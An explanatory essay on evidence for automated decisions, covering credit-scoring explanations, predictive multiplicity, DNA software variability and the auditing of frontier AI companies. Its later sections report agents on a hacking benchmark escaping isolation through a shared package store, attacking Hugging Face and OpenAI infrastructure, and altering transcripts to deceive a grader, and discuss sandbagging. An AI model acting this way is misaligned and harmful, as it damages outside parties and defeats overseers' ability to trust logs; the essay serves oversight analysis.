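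The Court of Justice instead held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. A general description of credit scoring would not meet this standard, nor would a complex formula or a detailed description of every step. The Vienna court could, however, accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. If the actual assessment differed from the score CK received, the company had to explain the difference.

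If the company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. Someone independent can then check the company's account even if CK can't.

The right has practical limits. It protects individuals, so the bakery's owner may not be able to use it if the bakery is a company. It also covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, and a bank may argue that its loan officer made the decision. Enforcement can be slow too. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained enough, more than five years before the Court of Justice's ruling. The national court still has to decide the dispute, according to the Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

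### Is a reason produced afterwards evidence?

If the bank asks its language model a week later why it refused the bakery a loan, the model writes a new text based on the file and the word "refuse". The bank can test this explanation by giving the model the same file and telling it that it had approved the loan. If the model justifies the approval just as fluently, its explanations are poor evidence of the reasons for its decisions.

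Other software estimates the reasons by changing a model's inputs and observing its output. In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the CFPB warned that such explanations "approximate models" and that lenders must be able to validate them. It added that a lender can't excuse missing reasons by calling its technology too complicated. The CFPB withdrew this document in May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, but the regulation still requires accurate reasons, and its section on refusals makes no exception for complex models.

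Validating the reasons is difficult because accepted tests can disagree, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. One test keeps only the facts that the explanation names and checks whether the model's score stays the same. Another removes those facts and checks how far the score falls. Suppose the bakery has a late payment, heavy debt and a short trading history, and the bank's model gives these refusal scores:

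| Facts the model receives | Refusal score |
|---|---|
| All three | 95 |
| Late payment only | 90 |
| Short trading history only | 20 |
| All except the late payment | 95 |
| All except the short trading history | 90 |

On the first test, the late payment is a much better explanation than the trading history, because it produces almost the full score by itself. On the second test, the trading history is better. Removing it lowers the score by five points, while removing the late payment changes nothing, because the debt keeps the score at 95. A bank allowed to pick the test after the decision could therefore give whichever reason it preferred.

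Shanklin and colleagues argue that tests of whether an explanation is faithful differ because "faithful" leaves several choices open, and that the explanation's purpose should guide those choices. They examined a US bank's proposed procedure for selecting the reasons given in refusal notices. The purpose of the notices and the rules for them justified some of the procedure's choices but left others unresolved.

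One unresolved choice is whom to compare the applicant with. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes a method that takes the difference between an applicant's score and a reference applicant's score and divides it exactly among groups of facts. The parts add up exactly even if the bank chose an unsuitable reference applicant, and they don't show which fact in a group the bank should name. If credit card borrowing lowered the score, the cause could be a high balance or a low credit limit, and the applicant would need to know which.

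The bank can get better evidence by experimenting on the version of the model that made the decision. It could delete the late payment from a copy of the stored file, then run the original and the edited copy 50 times each. If refusals fall from 45 to 5, the late payment clearly affects the model's decisions. This still doesn't explain the single run that decided the application. If the model instead refused the original file in only 60% of runs, an honest list of reasons would have to include chance.

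### When equally accurate models disagree

Even if the bank knows exactly why its model refused the bakery, another model that is just as accurate might have approved it. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020) measured it in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, using US data on reoffending. They compared the most accurate simple model they found with others that were at most 1% less accurate. The one that disagreed with it most changed the prediction for over 17% of people, and 44% of people received a different prediction from at least one of these other models.

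Those figures describe the worst case. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that disagreement may be far milder in practice, because it depends on how much the models' predictions overlap, not on how many models exist. Suppose, for example, that a bank has many models, each right about 97% of applicants, and picks two at random. If a share q of the models is wrong about a particular applicant, the two disagree about that applicant with probability 2q(1 − q). Averaged over all applicants, this is at most 2 × 0.03 × 0.97, or 5.8%. The average reaches that level only if 3% of the models are wrong about each applicant, and it falls to zero if all the models are wrong about the same 3% of applicants.

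*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, 2026) suggests measuring how much similar models disagree about each individual, and argues that reporting this could help providers meet the accuracy provisions of the EU's AI Act. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) proposes automating the cases on which models largely agree and referring the others to human experts. In its medical example, equally good models may rate the same patient as low, medium or high risk, so the patient's treatment could range from monitoring to intensive care.

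This would help the bakery if its application was a close call, but not if all the models shared the same mistake, because the bank would then refuse the bakery automatically and with more confidence. The referral also has to lead to a real review. Regulation B already requires that when a score falls in a grey band and a person then refuses the loan, the reasons come from both the score and the person's assessment.

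*Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) tests a procedure for making two models agree. Suppose one model estimates a 10% risk of default for a group of 500 businesses and the other estimates 30%. If 12% actually default, the developer lowers the second model's estimate for that group. Repeating these corrections makes the models agree about almost every business and can only improve their accuracy. But the businesses that most need an answer are the ones the lender refused, and it has no repayment data for them.

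### DNA software that gives a different number each time

Courts already deal with software whose results vary. A sample from a knife handle may contain DNA from three people, and forensic software can help assess whether a suspect was one of them. It calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed, divided by the probability if an unknown person did instead. A ratio of 1,000 means the data are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed, not that the suspect is 1,000 times more likely to be guilty.

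*TrueAllele Casework on Virginia DNA Mixture Evidence* explains that the TrueAllele program has to consider hundreds of variables, too many to calculate every combination. The program therefore uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that moves at random among the combinations and visits the more probable ones more often. If 40% of its visits are to combinations that include the suspect's DNA type, and one person in a million has that type, the likelihood ratio is roughly 0.4 divided by one millionth, or 400,000. On the next run the share may be 35%, giving 350,000. Chance has a larger effect when the program rarely visits the suspect's type.

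When analysts ran TrueAllele twice on each of 101 matches, the standard deviation of the likelihood ratio between runs was equivalent to a factor of about two. *Development and validation of open-source software for DNA mixture interpretation* reports a similar test of another program on 72 mixtures that contained the tested person's DNA. In 94.4% of them, the larger ratio was at most twice the smaller. The biggest gap was between about 3.3 billion and 1 billion, which would hardly change a jury's view, but a factor of two matters more when the ratio is 10.

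The random search can also fail. In *The impact of parameter variation in the quantification of forensic genetic evidence*, the program STRmix returned a ratio of zero in 17% of cases with two estimated contributors and 9% of those with three. A zero can mean that some of the person's DNA markers were missing from the mixture, or that the program never found the right combination. Laboratories normally run the calculation only once, so they could mistake a failed search for missing markers.

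Laboratories can validate such software by testing whether it distinguishes contributors from non-contributors in mixtures from known people. They also test how long the random search needs to be. In *Internal Validation of MaSTR™ Probabilistic Genotyping Software*, analysts ran each calculation five times and compared how much the results varied at different search lengths. They tried 40,000 and 80,000 steps for mixtures of two people, and up to 400,000 for four or five. In preliminary tests on mixtures of two or three people, searches of up to 400,000 steps took longer without improving the results.

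The laboratories ask whether the differences matter in practice, not whether the numbers are identical. In the survey *DNAmix 2021*, 42 of the 58 laboratories that used such software also adjusted the statistic they reported to allow for the random variation. A bank could apply the same caution by refusing a loan automatically only if at least 19 of 20 runs ended in refusal. But it can't validate its model as well as a laboratory can, because nobody can prepare a test set of loan applicants whose future is already known.

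US courts have reached different conclusions about whether defendants may examine the code. In 2015, a California appeals court ruled that Martell Chubbs, who was charged with murder, had not shown that his defence needed TrueAllele's source code, which the maker treated as a trade secret. In 2021, a New Jersey appeals court gave experts for another defendant, Corey Pickett, access to the same program's code under a confidentiality order so that they could challenge its reliability. The New Jersey approach seems better, because repeat runs can't reveal a programming mistake that affects them all, and an expert may have to read the code to find it.

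### Can someone reopen the decision?

People don't always repeat their decisions either. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery et al., 2012), 72 examiners were given pairs of fingerprints that they had already compared about seven months earlier. They repeated 89% of their identifications, and most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive". A loan officer works with less precise material and may well be less consistent. It would be unfair to reject a language model only because it doesn't always repeat its decisions, since the officer would also fail that test.

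But the bakery's owner needs someone who can correct a wrong figure, hear an explanation for the late payment and change the result, not an officer who makes the same decision twice. For many fully automated decisions, EU law gives people the right to human intervention and to contest the decision. Regulation B's section on refusals gives applicants reasons but no right to a second decision.

Running the model again is not an appeal, because it rewards persistence rather than a better case. If the model approves the bakery in 40% of runs, applying three times gives a 78% chance of at least one approval. Rerunning also doesn't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. Such a mistake can affect more applicants than one loan officer's bad habits, because several banks may rent the same model.

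A human appeal can also be worthless, for example if the reviewer has only two minutes and sees the model's refusal first. The bank should let the reviewer read the bakery's file before seeing the model's decision, and overturn that decision if necessary. Evidence about the process can then help the owner indirectly, by showing that reviewers have this power and use it.

Appeals also provide evidence about refused applicants, which repayment figures can't. If reviewers overturn 30 of 100 contested refusals, the bank has a problem, but it can't assume that 30% of all its refusals were wrong, since people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. To estimate the overall rate, it would have to give the same review to a random sample of uncontested refusals.

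## What evidence can outside auditors of frontier AI companies obtain?

The bank in these examples rents its language model, so its loan decisions depend partly on a company whose tests and records the bank can't inspect. Outside auditors may soon inspect some of those tests and records. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The accord had no deadlines, but in early December the companies agreed to several, listed in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

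By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to have held a meeting of an independent board committee on compliance. The commitments are still voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The deadline for hiring auditors also falls, awkwardly, a month before the deadline for the standards. Since each company will write its own standards, its auditor may end up judging it by its own definitions, as Facebook's auditors did when they used Meta's definition of "timely".

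Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed at the White House the need to build public confidence that AI works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Which description is more accurate will depend largely on what auditors are allowed to see.

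### What an auditor could ask for

The easiest evidence to get is what companies publish. With each new model, many release a system card, a document that describes the model's tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed outside assessments up to December 2025 and found that system cards often omitted details of the method and sometimes didn't name the outside evaluators. A reader also can't tell whether a company withheld or softened a bad result.

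An auditor can repeat some of the tests. Suppose a company reports that its model gave dangerous instructions on 3 of 1,000 prompts, and the auditor gets 7 on 1,000 new prompts of the same kind. If the true rate were the same, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time, so the auditor has no reason to doubt the company's figure. If the auditor got 20, there would be good reason to doubt it. The auditor can make this comparison without getting identical answers, but needs access to the version the company tested. Most of the evaluators in the review had only the access that ordinary customers have.

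Internal documents and interviews provide process evidence. An auditor might read the checklist for releasing a model and the record of who approved it, then ask staff whether they follow the checklist. Financial auditors treat staff answers as the weakest kind of evidence, but interviews can reveal what to look for in the files. If engineers mention that the company skipped a test to meet a launch date, the auditor knows which record to request.

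Some companies also write safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case for testing hacking agents might include the claim that they can't harm outsiders because each one runs in a sealed environment and can't contact the others. Each claim would need its own evidence, such as the results of attempts to break out. An auditor can see from the safety case which claims to challenge. But if the writers didn't notice that all the agents download software from the same place, that fact won't be in the safety case.

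### Reconstructing an attack that nobody could rerun

That is roughly what went wrong at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Many of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the agents found they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

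OpenAI asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The investigators couldn't question the main model, a research prototype that had run about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. Even with the model, a rerun would have needed thousands of agents, the software store as it stood on July 8, and Hugging Face's servers with the same weaknesses.

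They therefore worked from records, during three visits to OpenAI totalling six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included each agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text a model writes while it works out what to do. They also had 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of them fragments of files. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had assembled the data. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data and received it several times.

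The auditors had about 80 transcripts at the start of their first visit and about 285 by the second. OpenAI had selected those 285 by searching for signs of the break-in, and later calculated that they covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied every transcript that matched a simple search for use of the message board.

To check whether this larger set was complete, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for their authors in the transcripts. They traced 93 to the exact action that posted them and six more to a likely agent, but could not trace the last one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity. The sample alone doesn't quite support "well over", since 99 out of 100 is consistent with a true share as low as 94.6%, but even that is far above 30%. Because both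 sets of records came from OpenAI, the test is more likely to reveal accidental gaps than deliberate ones.

The transcripts also didn't show when each action happened, so the investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent had checked the clock. When they tested this method by hiding known times and estimating them, the median error was 12 seconds, but estimates could be hours off where an agent had rarely checked the clock.

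More unusually, the agents had altered some of the evidence. They believed that a grader would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they looked for ways to make the record show one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such false entries. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments but could not rule out subtler ones. Auditors of AI agents therefore have to ask whether the agents, as well as the company, could have edited the logs.

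### How sure were they about motive?

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* relayed OpenAI's early account, in which the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the grader worked.

Part of their evidence was an analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

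| Motive expressed in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Around 60% of the agents were mainly trying to learn about the grader, and roughly 30% were mainly trying to find solutions or transcripts. But the investigators thought these two motives were often hard to tell apart, and they didn't have time to check the classifications carefully.

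The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had run about 5% of the agents, make the classifications. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. It also made ordinary mistakes. When searching for altered transcripts, it missed one from the agent that had started the message board. Findings that something rarely happened are therefore less certain, including the finding that only three to six agents considered alerting a human and none did.

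Other records support the conclusion about the grader. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they had little use for stolen answers. They worried instead that the grader would reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. But OpenAI's grader did not read transcripts, and the calculated flags would have earned full marks. Someone who knew only how OpenAI had set up the test would have seen no reason for the agents to investigate the grader, because their mistaken belief appears only in what they wrote at the time.

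A chain of thought is better evidence than an explanation a bank requests a week after refusing a loan, because the model writes its chain of thought before it acts. The written reasoning may still leave out something that influenced the action. The investigators found no sign that agents had faked their reasoning to fool the grader, and the agents' work over several days matched what they wrote. It seems safe to conclude that most of the agents wanted to learn about the grader. The claim that this mattered more to them than finding solutions is weaker, because it rests mainly on the unchecked 60% and 30% figures.

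### Who sets the terms?

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and agreed with the investigators on the seven questions it would address. None of them covered how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or whether its planned fixes would work. The investigation also excluded the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after July 13. The public therefore got an independent account of what the agents did, but not of how well OpenAI had controlled them.

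OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. In return, the investigators could say publicly whether they thought their description left out an important redaction. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

Wijk and colleagues took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They were still not fully independent, because METR needs companies to let it in. They admit they knew a report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

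OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the investigation as a third-party assessment that informed the company's own analysis. OpenAI also hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. The investigators praised OpenAI's openness and called the exercise an excellent precedent. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, objected that OpenAI had demanded extremely restrictive terms and then taken full credit for allowing an independent investigation. The commenter wants investigators to have editorial independence and access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The commenter suggests that lawmakers consider requiring this for serious incidents if companies refuse.

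The critic is right that a company shouldn't decide which questions an independent investigator may answer. But the voluntary arrangement produced a detailed and unflattering report within seven weeks of the attack, and OpenAI twice invited the investigators back when they complained about gaps in the data. A company with more to hide could have refused. The Decoder reports that METR has proposed that companies log all such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. Those investigations would also cover how the agents' motives arose in training.

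The auditors hired under the accord will have a familiar conflict of interest if the companies pay them. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors missed accounting frauds for years, as a warning about auditors who depend on a few large clients. They recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between a company and its auditor. They also want a body like the PCAOB to oversee the auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, and would benefit from more demand for audits, but most of these proposals would make an auditor's work harder.

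### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues also propose that every audit state how much confidence it can support, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system, in several versions, and some internal information about it | Already possible |
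| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more | Parts of the models' inner workings, samples of logs, full safety cases, decision records, staff in several departments | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, and any area of concern | Not yet possible |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything needed to detect active deception by the company | Not yet possible |

Audits at the lower two levels may find honest mistakes but are less likely to detect deliberate deception. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It counts METR's earlier review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits.

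The investigation at OpenAI doesn't fit well on this scale. The investigators read far more raw material than an AAL-1 auditor would normally see, but they spent six days on one incident and did not assess the company's safeguards. Deep access to a narrow subject can support confident conclusions about that subject, but not about the whole company. The five commitments that Stan lists don't specify a level of assurance or what the auditor must examine, so a company could keep its commitment by hiring a firm to spend three weeks on one product.

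### Testing the wrong system

Such an audit could easily miss the greatest risk. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that ran most of the agents in July, so an audit of its products would not have covered it. GPT-5.6 Sol was available to the public, but OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking for these tests. An auditor who tested the public version would have learned little about how the model behaved without those filters. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including models that only its staff use.

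Even an audit of the right system can go out of date within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. The paper suggests that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw the finding automatically when any condition fails. For example, if an auditor has found an agent safe to use without internet access, that finding should lapse on the day the company connects the agent to the internet. Auditors could review slow-changing matters such as governance thoroughly at intervals, and use software to check for changes to the models every day.

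A model might also behave differently because it recognises a test. If it deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, it may do so on every run, so repeating the test won't help. At AAL-2, the auditor would use access to the model's inner workings to look for sandbagging, and could also compare the test results with transcripts of ordinary use. An agent that fails every hacking test but breaks into a server while fixing a bug has probably not shown its full ability in the tests.

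### Judging against what?

Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with accounting rules, but frontier AI auditors have no equivalent rules. Brundage and colleagues suggest using a combination of the company's own policies, the law and good industry practice, each of which leaves gaps. By their count, the policies of seven large developers fully cover information security, but only partly cover misuse, unintended behaviour, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. State laws in California and New York don't cover the social harms at all. An auditor who used only those policies and laws could give a company a clean report without examining some of the ways its models hurt people.

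The standards due in January could settle part of this if the companies make them specific enough to test. For example, a standard could require a person to review every serious alert about an agent within an hour.
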